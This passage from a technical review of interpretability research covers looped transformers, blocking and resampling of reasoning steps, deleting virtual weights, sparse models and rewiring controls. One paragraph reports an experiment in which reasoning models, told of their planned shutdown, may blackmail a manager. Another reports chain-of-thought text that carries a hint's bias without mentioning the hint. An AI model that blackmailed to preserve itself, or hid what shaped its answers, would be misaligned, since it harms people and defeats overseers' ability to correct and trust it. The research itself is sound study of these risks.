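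A gain from back-patching is evidence that the late state contains useful information that was computed too late for the earlier layers to use. The intact model's forward pass has no connection from late layers to early ones, so the gain doesn't show that the model normally sends information backward.

### Building loops into pretrained models

Repeating layers is unreliable in a model that was not trained with a loop. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) reports that simply repeating the middle layers degrades the output. *Training-Free Looped Transformers* (2026) improved results without training, but it controlled each step with methods for solving differential equations, which combine several passes into one update. Other researchers train the model to use the loop.

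Shapiro (2026), in *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model*, divided the 24 layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B into three parts. The first six layers, called the prelude, run once and produce a representation $p$ of the input. The next 12 form a block $B$ that runs repeatedly, and the last six turn the result into an answer. After the first loop, the block receives a mixture of its previous output $h_k$ and the prelude's representation:

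$$u_k = h_k + g\,\big(W_p\,p + W_h\,h_k - h_k\big), \qquad h_{k+1} = B(u_k).$$

Training sets the matrices $W_p$ and $W_h$ and the number $g$, which controls the strength of the mixing.

The block needs the input again because the list in the prompt has to stay available while the model works out its answer. The list states who passes to whom, for example "Ben passes to Max. Max passes to Eve", and the model has to work out where someone ends up after a given number of passes. Each loop changes the answer so far, but attention within a loop reads only the current states, so the loop also transforms the model's representation of the list. Without a fresh copy, the model could gradually lose the information in the list. Shapiro adds that without this copy the states move away from those of the original training within a few loops.

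After training, the model performed one step per loop. Its accuracy stayed at 70% or higher on problems of up to 18 steps, about 1.5 times the number it had trained on. Across all lengths, it solved 84% of the problems, compared with 72% for a model of the same size that wrote out its steps. On problems of more than ten steps, it solved 53% and the other model solved 2.5%. But the skill barely carried over to versions of the task written in ordinary sentences until Shapiro trained the model on those too.

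In *Retrofitting Recurrent Vision–Language Models from Pretrained Backbones* (2026), Iyengar, Geiger and Kühne removed six of the 22 language layers from a model that reads images and text. They then trained it to run eight of the remaining layers six times, supplying the input again on each loop. The looped model averaged 58.1 on nine tests. With the same further training, the shortened model without a loop averaged 52.4 and the full-length model averaged 55.8.

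A model trained with a fixed number of loops worked only at that number, so it had come to depend on the loop. Training with varying numbers of loops made the model more flexible, but running more loops than it was trained on still didn't improve its results. The dependence developed during retraining, so it is not evidence that the original model had a hidden loop.

Some looped models don't need their input supplied again. Iyengar and colleagues got better results with a simple linear mixture of state and input than with no mixing, but two versions that were more elaborate did worse than no mixing. *Closing the Loop* (2026) reinserted the original token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, at every loop. Training loss was higher with this addition (1.90 to 1.91) than without it (1.78).

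*Extending Reasoning in Typed Decision Models via Looping* (2026) also found no reliable benefit from several ways of supplying the input again. In its newly tested models, the only statistically clear changes were losses of 1.5 and 1.4 points. Those models used a damped loop, which limits how far the state moves on each pass. Damping may keep enough of the input in the state that another copy adds little.

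Loops also take extra computation, and they may not improve larger models. Sukthanker and Cameron (2026), in *There Is No Free Loop*, added loops to Qwen models with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters. Only the smallest looped model did better than both the same model trained without a loop and the best other use of the same computation. At 4 and 9 billion parameters, the looped models did no better than the same models trained without a loop.

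Some new designs add a backward connection between tokens instead. *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026) feeds the last layer's state at one token into the input for the next, so information from the late layers no longer has to pass through the chosen word. Training is harder because each state depends on the one before. The method approximates the loop by running the model over the whole text several times, and $k$ runs train the connection over $k-1$ steps. *Attention Latent Feedback* also sends individual layers' outputs to layers at the same or lower depth at the next token.

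### Blocking and resampling reasoning steps

Much of a reasoning model's computation goes through the text loop, because the model writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. An early sentence can affect a later one directly, when later tokens attend to it, or indirectly, through the text the model writes in between. Experiments differ in which of these routes they change.

| Experiment | What later tokens read at the step | Text after the step |
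|---|---|---|
| Replace the step and keep the text after it | The replacement | Original |
| Block attention to the step and keep the text after it | Nothing | Original |
| Replace the step and generate the rest again | The replacement | New |

Keeping the text fixed cuts the loop, because the change can no longer affect which words come next. But blocking a sentence still changes the model's internal states at the sentences after it, and the model uses those states when processing later tokens.

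Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, compared blocking with resampling in a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They used one correct and one incorrect solution to each of ten difficult mathematics problems, with an average of 144 sentences per solution. To measure a sentence's total effect, they generated 100 continuations that included it and 100 that restarted just before it. They kept only the restarted continuations whose new sentence had a different meaning, then compared their final answers with those from the first set. To measure the direct effect, they left the text unchanged, blocked attention to the sentence in every head and layer, and recorded how the predictions for each later sentence changed.

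In one problem, the model must find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first multiplies five digits by four and gets 20, which is wrong because the leading 6 needs only three binary digits. In its 13th sentence, it switches to a plan to convert the number to decimal, and the share of continuations that reach the right answer, 19, rises sharply. Forcing the model to answer immediately after that sentence does not show the sentence's importance, because the benefit comes only after the model has written out the calculation and read it back.

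Sentences that stated a plan or expressed doubt about earlier steps had larger total effects than those that stated recalled facts or calculations. The blocking and resampling scores for sentence pairs had an average rank correlation of only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected because the tests measure different effects and resampling is noisy. Bogdan and colleagues also caution that blocking attention puts the model in an unfamiliar state, and that a result may have several sufficient causes.

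Later work has questioned what the blocking scores represent. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) notes that they measure how predictions change across the whole vocabulary rather than the effect on the sentence the model wrote. They also come from blocking one sentence at a time, so they could miss a fact that the model states twice. The paper's method can combine results from blocking several steps together. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) found that blocking scores for QwQ-32B on competition mathematics did not match the dependencies expressed in the text. A sentence that refers to an earlier step may therefore not depend on it in the way a reader would assume.

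Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Opening*, separated the two routes more cleanly by studying the first word of the reasoning. Three distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 reason at length after "Okay" and more briefly after "First" or "To". The researchers replaced only this word, kept the next 199 tokens and let the model continue. In the smallest model, using "To" in place of a word that leads to long reasoning cut the remaining reasoning on school mathematics problems from 1,461 tokens to 419, while accuracy fell from 88.6% to 86.3%. The 199 tokens in between can't explain the difference because they were identical.

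Liu and colleagues then looked for positions where the first word most affected the next-token probabilities. The top 10% of positions accounted for 69 to 82% of the total difference. Blocking attention to the first word only at sensitive positions shrank the gap in length between outputs starting with "First" and those starting with "Okay" by 51 to 96%. As a control, they blocked it at every third position, which affected more positions but reduced the gap less.

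Another experiment left attention unchanged and used the "Okay" model's probabilities at the sensitive positions of a text that began with "First". The reasoning became 3.7 to 7.9 times as long. At each position, this directly changes the odds of one token, but the model reads that token again and its later choices build on it. The experiments changed sensitive positions as a group, so they don't show which ones matter most.

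### Steps that return and hints that persist

A model may also write a removed idea again later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the text. They tested four reasoning models in a fictional scenario where an AI agent learns that a manager plans to shut it down and is having an affair, and may blackmail the manager. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them hardly changed the rate of blackmail or other responses (a KL divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003). Removing sentences that set out a plan had larger effects. This suggests that written statements about survival have little effect on the response, but a model could still have a survival motive without writing it down.

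The effect also depends on where the replacement sentence comes from. Handwritten sentences, or sentences from another context, had an average effect close to zero. Sentences that the model itself produced at that point had much larger effects, and some types eliminated blackmail. The model often ignored or overrode text that didn't fit its reasoning, so the reasoning may still matter even when an artificial edit has little effect.

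Macar and colleagues also cut the direct route from a hint to the answer. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. For 40 questions, they picked a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied its opening sentences into a prompt without the hint, adding a few more each time, and sampled 100 continuations. The share of continuations that gave the hinted answer generally rose gradually as they included more sentences, so the text can pass on the hint's bias without mentioning the hint.

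They selected reasoning that ended in the hinted answer, so their result doesn't show what share of a typical hint's effect goes through the text. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) estimated the effect through the text separately from the effect that bypasses it, and found that hints also had an effect through reasoning that didn't mention them.

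## Deleting individual weights

Experiments on signals show what a connection does on the inputs researchers try. The learned weights are the same for every input, so anyone who knew which weights mattered could describe a network's connections in general, much as a programmer can read a program without running it. Those weights are hard to identify because many others, including some of the largest, do nothing useful.

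### Why a large weight need not matter

Suppose a model represents three features (properties of the text, such as being in French) in a residual stream with two dimensions. It gives each feature a direction of length 1, with 120 degrees between them. Later components read each feature along its own direction, so the virtual weight from a feature to its own reader is 1, and the virtual weight to each of the other two readers is −0.5. The model needs only the three weights of 1, but it also gets six weights of −0.5 because three directions can't all be perpendicular in two dimensions.

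These six are interference weights. If the readers ignore negative values, the interference causes no error while only one feature is active. When two are active at full strength, each reads as 0.5 instead of 1. A model can therefore fit many links into a narrow stream with little error, as long as the features that interfere are rarely active together.

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, trained a small network twice, with different random seeds, to pass 100 features through 20 dimensions. The useful weights were clearly positive both times, but the interference weights in the two copies were unrelated. In a second network with a more complicated task, useful weights and interference weights overlapped in size, so size could not separate them. A more reliable test is to delete each weight and see whether the loss rises.

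### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Anthropic's study *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* applies this test to the one-layer transformer described earlier, which has a residual stream of 256 dimensions and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. The researchers replaced its feed-forward block with a transcoder, a second network trained to reproduce the block's output using features that are easier to interpret than neurons. They multiplied out the matrices to turn the model's 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights. With a correction for the transcoder's errors, the expanded model computes exactly what the original does.

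Deleting a virtual weight removes a single connection, whatever the input. No edit to the original parameters has the same effect, because each parameter contributes to many virtual weights.

The study scores each weight in two ways. Effectiveness is the size of the weight's effect on the output, whether good or bad:

$$\text{effectiveness}(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\text{Var}_p(a)\big].$$

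Here $a$ lists the weight's contributions to all the logits, and the variance weights each token by its probability $p$. The result approximates the KL divergence between the outputs with and without the weight. For a weight that feeds a single logit $j$ from a source with activity $s$, it becomes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\big].$$

Suppose a source is active, with $s = 1$, at one position in 100. A weight of 1 to a token with a probability of 0.5 at those positions has an effectiveness of 0.00125 nats. A weight of 2 to a token with a probability of 0.00001 there has an effectiveness of 0.0000002 nats. The second weight is twice as large but less effective because it supports a token that other routes have already made very unlikely.

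Helpfulness is the average change in loss when the experimenter deletes the weight:

$$\text{helpfulness}(w) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[L_{\text{without } w} - L_{\text{with } w}\big].$$

It is positive if the weight improves the model's predictions and negative if it makes them worse.

The link from "IN" to "utions" shows how a weight's effectiveness and helpfulness can differ from its size. The model correctly completes ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after "IN". Of its three main routes, the direct route favours " Mrs", attention favours "ely" and the feed-forward block favours "ATION", but all three give "E" a fairly high score, so "E" ranks first overall. The direct route's largest weight from "IN" goes to "utions", which never follows "IN". That weight is about a thousandth as effective as the best weights from "IN", and its helpfulness is negative. Sorting by effectiveness instead of size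 puts "T" first and "E" second, both plausible continuations.

A weight's size is sometimes, but not always, a good guide to its importance. One feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights raise the tokens that make up Chinese characters. Another responds to word endings in French and other European languages, but its largest weights raise tokens in Arabic script.

### How many weights the model needs

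In a sample of 1,111 virtual weights, the most effective ones were all helpful. Within each type of link, the most effective helpful weight had at least ten times the effect of any harmful one. Helpful and harmful weights were mixed in the middle of the effectiveness range, so effectiveness can't separate them there.

The Anthropic researchers next deleted weights together, starting with the least effective.

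| Share of virtual weights deleted | Rise in loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.01 |
| 85% | 0.07 |

Deleting 99% leaves about as many virtual weights as the original model has parameters, and it does serious damage.

To estimate how many weights help, the researchers measured the helpfulness of a second sample of 7,765 weights. On average, 47.6% lowered the loss. If that share holds throughout the model, about 158 million virtual weights are helpful, more than 50 times the number of original parameters. Some of the estimates are too uncertain to tell whether the weight helps or hurts, but counting only the clear cases still leaves tens of millions of helpful weights.

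Most of the helpful weights help very little. About 2.4% of all virtual weights account for 90% of the total helpfulness in the sample. That 2.4% would still be 8 million weights, nearly three times the original number.

The researchers conclude that removing interference won't by itself make the model readable. They suspect the units are wrong. If tokens fell into groups, such as languages or parts of speech, the same computation might need far fewer links. They have not yet found a set of units that achieves this.

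### Training a model with few weights

Another way to avoid interference is to train a model with few nonzero weights. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025). They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights, until about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models.

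They tested the models on 20 tasks, each with two possible continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they trained masks over neurons and other small units to find the smallest circuit that reached a set loss with everything outside it replaced by average values. The circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in a dense model (one with no limit on its weights) that predicted general text equally well.

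The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another identifies its type. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string. These components have only 41 edges to the rest of the network, so someone might be able to trace the circuit from the weights alone. Deleting the circuits from otherwise intact models severely damaged performance, so the models relied on them for these tasks.

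Better evidence comes from a circuit that closes nested lists. It measures nesting depth by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the whole text. If the full, unpruned model works this way, a long list should dilute the average and make the model use too few closing brackets. Gao and colleagues found that the model does make this mistake.

Other circuits may not describe the model as well. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, largely reproduced the difference in circuit size, then pruned a weight-sparse model for the nonsense task of writing "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for choosing correctly between "he" and "she". Since pruning can produce a circuit for a task the model never learned, it can also produce a false circuit for a task the model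 does perform.

Drori also pruned a model 100 times on prompts such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the answer is "him". The two people always had different genders, so a pruned circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second person's gender. On prompts with two people of the same gender, the intact model was still right 81% of the time, but many of the circuits were almost always wrong.

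This criticism applies to the pruning and leaves open whether sparse training makes the weights themselves easier to understand. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested that one weight at a time. They deleted a weight, recorded where the predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule $f$ for those places, such as "the current word is 'import' or 'from'". They then restored the weight only where the rule applied and measured

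$$\text{recovery}(f) = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_{\varnothing} - L_0},$$

where $L_0$ is the intact model's loss, $L_{\varnothing}$ the loss without the weight and $L_f$ the loss after the partial restoration. To pass, a rule had to recover at least 75% of the effect, while restoring the weight everywhere else could recover at most 25%. The rule also had to apply to no more than half of the text, and the result had to hold on new samples.

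| Model | Non-zero weights that pass |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's weight-sparse model | 15.0% |
| Drori's weight-sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model of the same design | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 0.4% |

Drori's two models share a design and training text, so the gap between them is good evidence that sparse training helps. But most non-zero weights fail even in the best model. The rules are mostly based on one or a few neighbouring tokens, so a weight with a more complex role would fail too. Even when a rule passes, we learn only when the weight matters, not what the weight computes.

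### Parts that must be removable in any combination

Single weights in dense models are rarely this easy to describe, so Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, looked for better units. Their method, from the company Goodfire, splits each weight matrix into simple parts:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top} + \Delta.$$

Part $c$ reads its input along the direction $v_c$ and writes along $u_c$, while $\Delta$ is whatever the parts leave out. A separate network estimates each part's importance $g_c$, from 0 to 1, at every position in the text. The test then multiplies each part by a mask $m_c$:

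$$W' = \sum_c m_c\,u_c v_c^{\top}, \qquad g_c \le m_c \le 1.$$

The experimenter has to keep any part with an importance of 1, but can keep, weaken or remove any part with an importance of 0. The output should stay nearly the same for every permitted combination of these choices.

Removing all the supposedly unimportant parts at once would be a weaker test than removing different combinations of them, because their effects can cancel. Suppose two parts add 3 and −3 to an output. Removing both changes nothing, so both look unnecessary, but removing either one changes the output by 3. A model has too many combinations to try them all, so Braun and colleagues train the parts against random combinations and against an adversary, a procedure that adjusts the masks to do as much damage as possible.

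They applied the method to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. The method used about 10,000 parts, of which an average of 205 were important at any one position. They then looked for circuits that predict "her" after "The princess lost", with and without the adversary, to see what it adds. The intact model gives "her" a probability of 0.586.

| Parts in the circuit | Probability with the other parts removed | Probability when the adversary sets the other parts |
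|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.895 | Below 0.0005 |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |

The six parts form two routes that make sense. One carries the information that a princess is female, and the other makes pronouns more likely after "lost". But these routes work only when the parts that favour other words are removed. The circuit also does better than the whole model, which is itself a warning sign.

Results on a second task also support the larger circuits. After "< u , v", the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing the parts through which attention layer 1 (counting from zero) writes at the last position lowers this to 0.015. Removing the same parts from a 158-part circuit has almost the same effect (0.021) when the adversary sets the other parts. When the other parts are simply removed, the probability stays near 1, so the usual test would not have revealed the layer's importance.

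The parts are still far from fully robust. When the adversary takes 20 adjustment steps, the altered output has a KL divergence of 0.83 from the original, and with 320 steps this rises to 40.2, so some combinations of "unimportant" parts can ruin the prediction. Braun and colleagues don't think complete robustness is the right goal, because an adversary can also build up harmless interference until it does damage. They haven't settled how much robustness is enough.

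The researchers also redirected one connection. A component in a middle layer responds to the first character of an emoticon, and they changed its writing direction so that the model would follow that character with "o", as in the surprised face ":o". The edit worked, but training a small set of extra weights on 947 examples gave the same result with fewer side effects.

### What single deletions miss

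Helpfulness measures each weight while all the others are in place, so it can miss backups, just as removing one head at a time can. The estimate that 2.4% of the virtual weights supply 90% of the helpfulness has this weakness because it adds up separate effects. The estimates of the harm from deleting 70% and 85% of the weights are more reliable, because those weights were deleted together.

The effects of different weights can also cancel out. In Anthropic's model, one feature responds to line breaks in code. Position in the text affects this feature both directly and through attention, and the two contributions add up to a nearly constant value. The feature's largest positive weights are the direct ones from position, so those weights alone would suggest that it tracks position. Deleting only the direct weights would upset the balance, while deleting both sets would remove little more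 than a constant.

Even when an experimenter deletes two parts together, the interaction between them can depend on the scale used to measure it. In the ">" task, removing two feed-forward parts separately lowered the probability from 0.547 to 0.158 and 0.243, and removing both lowered it to 0.046. The separate drops add up to 0.69, more than the joint drop of 0.50, so neither part looks like a backup for the other. In log probability, the joint loss of 2.48 is larger than the sum of the separate losses, 2.05, as expected if the parts were backups.

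### Do the results carry over to ordinary models?

Testing every virtual weight is impossible in a large model. Ten million features would have $10^{14}$ possible links between them, and Olah and colleagues expect that researchers may eventually need billions of features. The one-layer model is also unusual because it has no normalisation, so its virtual weights are fixed numbers. Its loss was still falling when training stopped, so longer training might have removed some of the interference.

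Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability. Barez and colleagues note that keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights is still difficult. Gao and colleagues therefore trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with simple maps between their internal values. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and mapped the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. The two models evidently represent this information in related ways, though they may not process it with the same circuit.

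In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) approximate each weight matrix of an ordinary model as the product of two matrices that are mostly zeros, so each unit between the two has few connections. After they replaced all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices in GPT-2 small and adjusted the remaining values, the loss was 3.44. A model they trained from scratch with sparse weights reached 3.45 but used more than 100 times as much text.

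On two of four tasks, deleting the circuits from this sparse-trained model did almost no harm or improved performance. That seems to conflict with OpenAI's results, but only about 68% of this model's weights were zero, far fewer than in OpenAI's sparsest models. Goodfire's original method did not reproduce a single GPT-2 matrix accurately enough for Yan and colleagues to compare circuits. Their own method found smaller circuits than its rivals in Qwen3.5-27B, though they replaced only one of that model's matrices.

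Some ordinary models depend heavily on a few individual weights. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) set to zero a few weights that earlier work had linked to extremely large internal signals. Perplexity rose 3,663-fold in OLMo-1B, from 9.59 to 42,024 in OLMo-7B, and by orders of magnitude in three other models. In five further models, they chose weights by size alone, and deleting them had no measurable effect. Size is therefore an unreliable guide to a weight's importance in full-scale models too. The apparent damage also depends on the test. After the deletion, OLMo-7B could no longer predict ordinary text, but it still answered 60.5% of a set of four-option questions correctly, down from 73.3%.

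## Randomly rewired networks as controls

Besides deleting weights to see what a network loses without them, researchers can use rewiring to test whether the exact wiring matters at all. They scramble the connections at random while keeping some coarse features, such as the number of connections, and check whether the scrambled network does as well as the original. If it does, its performance depends on those coarse features and not on which connection goes where.

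### Shuffled pruning masks

An early example comes from pruning, which means deleting weights to make a network smaller. Some methods choose the weights before training starts, which could also reduce the compute needed for training. In *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) tested several of these methods on image classifiers. They shuffled which weights were deleted within each layer, keeping the number the same, then trained the network as usual. Accuracy stayed the same or improved. The methods had found good proportions of weights to delete from each layer, but their choice of individual weights within a layer didn't improve accuracy.

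Su, Chen and colleagues (2020) got a similar result in *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods*, and also found that the methods worked just as well when they chose weights using scrambled images with random labels. *Why is Pruning at Initialization Immune to Reinitializing and Shuffling?* (2021) examined the reason and found that shuffling hardly changes the distribution of the remaining weights. Frankle and colleagues report that shuffling does lower accuracy when pruning is done after training, so those methods do pick out particular weights.

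Newer methods can pass the test early in training. Arora and Teuscher (2025), in *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search*, choose all the weights together instead of scoring each one alone. With 1.44% of the weights left in a small classifier, they reached 80.3% accuracy, compared with 62.6 to 70.2% for three older methods that fail the test. But they chose the weights after 7.5 passes through the training data, not before training. Frankle and colleagues found that older methods also improve and become sensitive to shuffling when applied later, so timing may explain part of the gain.

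In *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Kuhn, Weyrauch and colleagues (2026) studied image classifiers that learn a probability distribution for each weight. They found that the models vary in how much they depend on which weights remain after pruning and on those weights' starting values.

### Swapping the ends of two connections

Keeping only the number of connections per layer is a loose control, because some nodes may gain many connections and others lose most of theirs. Biologists often use a stricter one, which Alcaraz, List and colleagues (2016), in *Robust de novo pathway enrichment with KeyPathwayMiner 5*, credit to Maslov and colleagues. It takes two connections at random and exchanges their ends:

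$$(a,b),\ (c,d)\ \longrightarrow\ (a,d),\ (c,b).$$

Here $(a,b)$ is a connection from node $a$ to node $b$. After the swap, $a$ and $c$ still send one connection each, and $b$ and $d$ still receive one each. The experimenter rejects any swap that would duplicate an existing connection or join a node to itself, and repeats the swap with other connections until little of the original wiring remains. This is called a double-edge swap, or degree-preserving rewiring, where a node's degree is its number of connections.

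Cho, Kang and Kim (2026), in *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks*, used randomly rewired networks as controls to test the wiring of a fruit fly. They started from the connectome of one male fly's central nervous system, a map of its 166,700 neurons and 25.6 million connections. They built an artificial network with the same connections, ignored the measured strengths and trained one number for each connection.

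One network learned to add whole numbers with sums of up to 100. Another received simulated sensations in the fly's legs and learned to describe them in simple English. To get a language item right, it had to match each of two scenes that differed only in the order of events to its description. For the controls, the researchers made five swaps per connection, which left about 0.6% of the original connections in place. They then trained the rewired networks in the same way.

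| Task | Fly wiring | Rewired, average | Rewired, range | Number of rewired networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, new problems | 92.8% | 67.9% | 63.6–72.5% | 3 |
| Language, new combinations (chance is 16.7%) | 71.4% | 46.6% | 37.0–58.9% | 20 |

No rewired network matched the fly wiring on either task. On the addition task, the worst of four runs with the fly wiring still scored 78.8%. On the language task, the fly network ranked first out of 21, which would happen by chance about 5% of the time if its wiring gave no advantage. The size of the language gap is less certain, because it shrank from 26 points to between 12 and 16 when Cho and colleagues tried three other placements of the word inputs and outputs. They had developed their settings at the original placement, which may have favoured the fly wiring there.

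The swaps preserve the number of connections at each neuron, so that number can't explain the difference. Cho and colleagues also measured what else the swaps preserved and what they destroyed.

| Property | Fly wiring | Rewired |
|---|---|---|
| Connections into and out of each neuron | Original | Same |
| Outputs that the inputs can reach | 100% | 100% |
| Neurons in the largest group that can all reach one another | 99.2% | 99.2% |
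| Average steps from word inputs to an output | 1.51 | 1.51 |
| Connections with a partner running the other way | 29.9% | 0.5% |
| Average steps from sensory inputs to an output | 2.55 | 1.38 |

The experiment shows that something beyond the number of connections helps, but it doesn't identify the cause. The fly's advantage could come from its two-way connections, its longer sensory routes or some other pattern that the swaps broke up, such as tightly connected groups of neurons.

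### Side effects of rewiring

Random rewiring can also give a network a useful feature that the original lacks. In *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison*, Park (2026) evolved simulated animals that search for food. Some started with a compressed version of a fly connectome and others with rewired versions. In the fly wiring, only 0.012% of the output from the smell neurons goes straight to the neurons that carry commands to the body. Double-edge swaps raised this direct share to 10.6%, because a randomly chosen target is often a neuron that carries these commands.

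The rewired animals finished 0.20 units of fitness ahead, although average fitness over the whole run, Park's main measure, did not clearly differ. Park then kept every connection that left a sensory neuron or entered a motor neuron and swapped only the rest. The difference at the end shrank to 0.002.

Park checked that the shortcut was responsible by adding it to the fly wiring, which raised fitness by 0.44. Rewiring the same kinds of connection without creating shortcuts left fitness almost unchanged. The first comparison had therefore mostly tested the value of a direct route from smell to movement. The swaps also shortened the sensory routes in Cho and colleagues' networks, but those networks did worse than the original, so this side effect doesn't always make the control perform better.

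Rewiring has another side effect when the connections have measured strengths. Bertamini, Calamita and colleagues (2026), in *Is Newborn Wiring Special?*, point out that it changes both which regions are connected and which connection gets which strength. They used human connectomes from brain scans as fixed networks and trained only a final layer to read the result. If $s(A)$ is the score of the real network $A$, and the rewired networks have an average score $\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma$, then

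$$\frac{s(A)-\mu}{\sigma} = \underbrace{\frac{\bar{s}(A)-\mu}{\sigma}}_{\text{wiring}} + \underbrace{\frac{s(A)-\bar{s}(A)}{\sigma}}_{\text{placement of strengths}}.$$

Here $\bar{s}(A)$ is the average score when the real connections are kept but their strengths are reassigned by the same rule as in the controls. In 200 adult brains, the real network led the controls by 0.98 standard deviations when the strengths were shuffled. The wiring accounted for 0.70 standard deviations of that lead, so the placement of the strengths accounted for 28% of it. Under two other rules for reassigning strengths, placement accounted for 56% and 75%.

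Newborn connectomes had a larger advantage over random wiring, but an artificial network with mostly local connections and a few long ones did as well or better, so the advantage wasn't unique to brains.

A control therefore has to keep every feature except the one under test. Double-edge swaps can test whether anything beyond the number of connections at each node matters. They can't isolate the effect of two-way connections, because they also change path lengths. That test needs a control that removes the two-way connections and keeps the paths. In practice it's hard to change only one feature of a graph, so Park's approach is often more realistic. It adds the suspected feature to the original graph and compares the result with that of an equally large change that leaves the feature out.

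### Training again after rewiring

Cho and colleagues trained every network from scratch, so their experiment tests what a network with a given wiring can learn, not what a trained network relies on. Two networks with different wirings might both learn to add perfectly, yet each would fail if someone scrambled its connections after training, because its weights fit only its own wiring. That failure would show that the trained weights depended on the old connections, but not that the old wiring was better.

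Dhiman (2026), in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, shows what happens when an experiment mixes the two questions. The study compared a network wired like the fly's visual system with a random graph on detecting the direction of a moving edge. When both started from weights trained on the fly wiring, the fly network's loss after five training steps was 0.514 and the random graph's was 0.698. When both started from the same random weights, the random graph's loss was lower by 0.002.

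Dhiman also found no clear advantage over networks rewired by double-edge swaps, but this is weaker evidence. Training lasted only five or ten steps, so the result doesn't show what either network could eventually learn. The rewiring also used only 0.17 swaps per connection, which left roughly 70% of the connections unchanged. Cho and colleagues made about 30 times as many swaps per connection and trained for much longer.

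Even long retraining may not remove the advantage of inherited weights. Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, tested a mirrored version of the same visual system. The mirrored version should perform nearly as well as the original, and Liu constructed weights that brought its error within 0.07 of the original's. But when it inherited the original's weights, it did worse than a spatially shuffled network in all 50 trained models. The ranking stayed the same after ten times as much retraining. After 50 times as much, the ranking depended on which trained model Liu started from.

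### Permuting a readout layer

Rewiring can also test an observer of the network instead of the network itself. Language models can sometimes predict a small network's output from its weights alone. They may work through the calculation or recognise statistical patterns in the weights that tend to go with certain outputs. In *When Can a Rewiring Control Test LLM Weight Readers?*, Kumar and Najan (2026) tell these apart by changing what the network computes while keeping the statistics within each layer the same.

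They do this by permuting the columns of the readout, the final matrix that turns the hidden units' values into scores for each answer. Each hidden unit then feeds the scores that another unit used to feed. Suppose there are two hidden units with values 3 and 1, and the readout $W$ is the identity matrix. With $P$ for the permutation,

$$W h = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W P h = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\3\end{pmatrix}.$$

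The network now picks the second answer instead of the first. Yet each matrix still has two ones and two zeros, columns of length 1, and two singular values (the factors by which a matrix stretches its main directions) equal to 1. A reader that relies on such statistics should give the same answer as before, while one that does the calculation should give the new answer. If both hidden values were 2, the permutation would not change the output, so the experimenter has to check for a change.

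Earlier tests moved each hidden unit's incoming weights together with its readout column. This leaves the network's function unchanged, so both kinds of reader would still give the same correct answer.

Kumar and Najan set four conditions for an informative test:

- The preserved statistics must predict the target on the original networks. Otherwise the reader has no shortcut to use, and the test can't show that it avoided one.
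- The permutation must leave those statistics intact and change the target in most networks.
- The change must be specific to the chosen permutation. If a random swap of columns has much the same effect, a reader can match the new result without following the actual rewiring.
- The experimenter must know which model produced the answers.

They added the specificity condition only after their first results showed they needed it. None of the natural settings they tried met all four conditions. The table leaves out the second condition, which every setting met.

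| Networks and target | Statistics predict the target | Change is specific | Known reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny networks, read by GPT-6.1 Sol | No | Yes | No |
| Tiny networks, read by Qwen3.8-27B | No | Yes | Yes |
| Digit classifiers, accuracy | No | Not tested | No reader |
| Photo classifiers, accuracy | Partly | No | No reader |
| Photo classifiers, answer for each image | No | Yes | No reader |
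| Networks with a planted rule | Yes | Yes | Yes |

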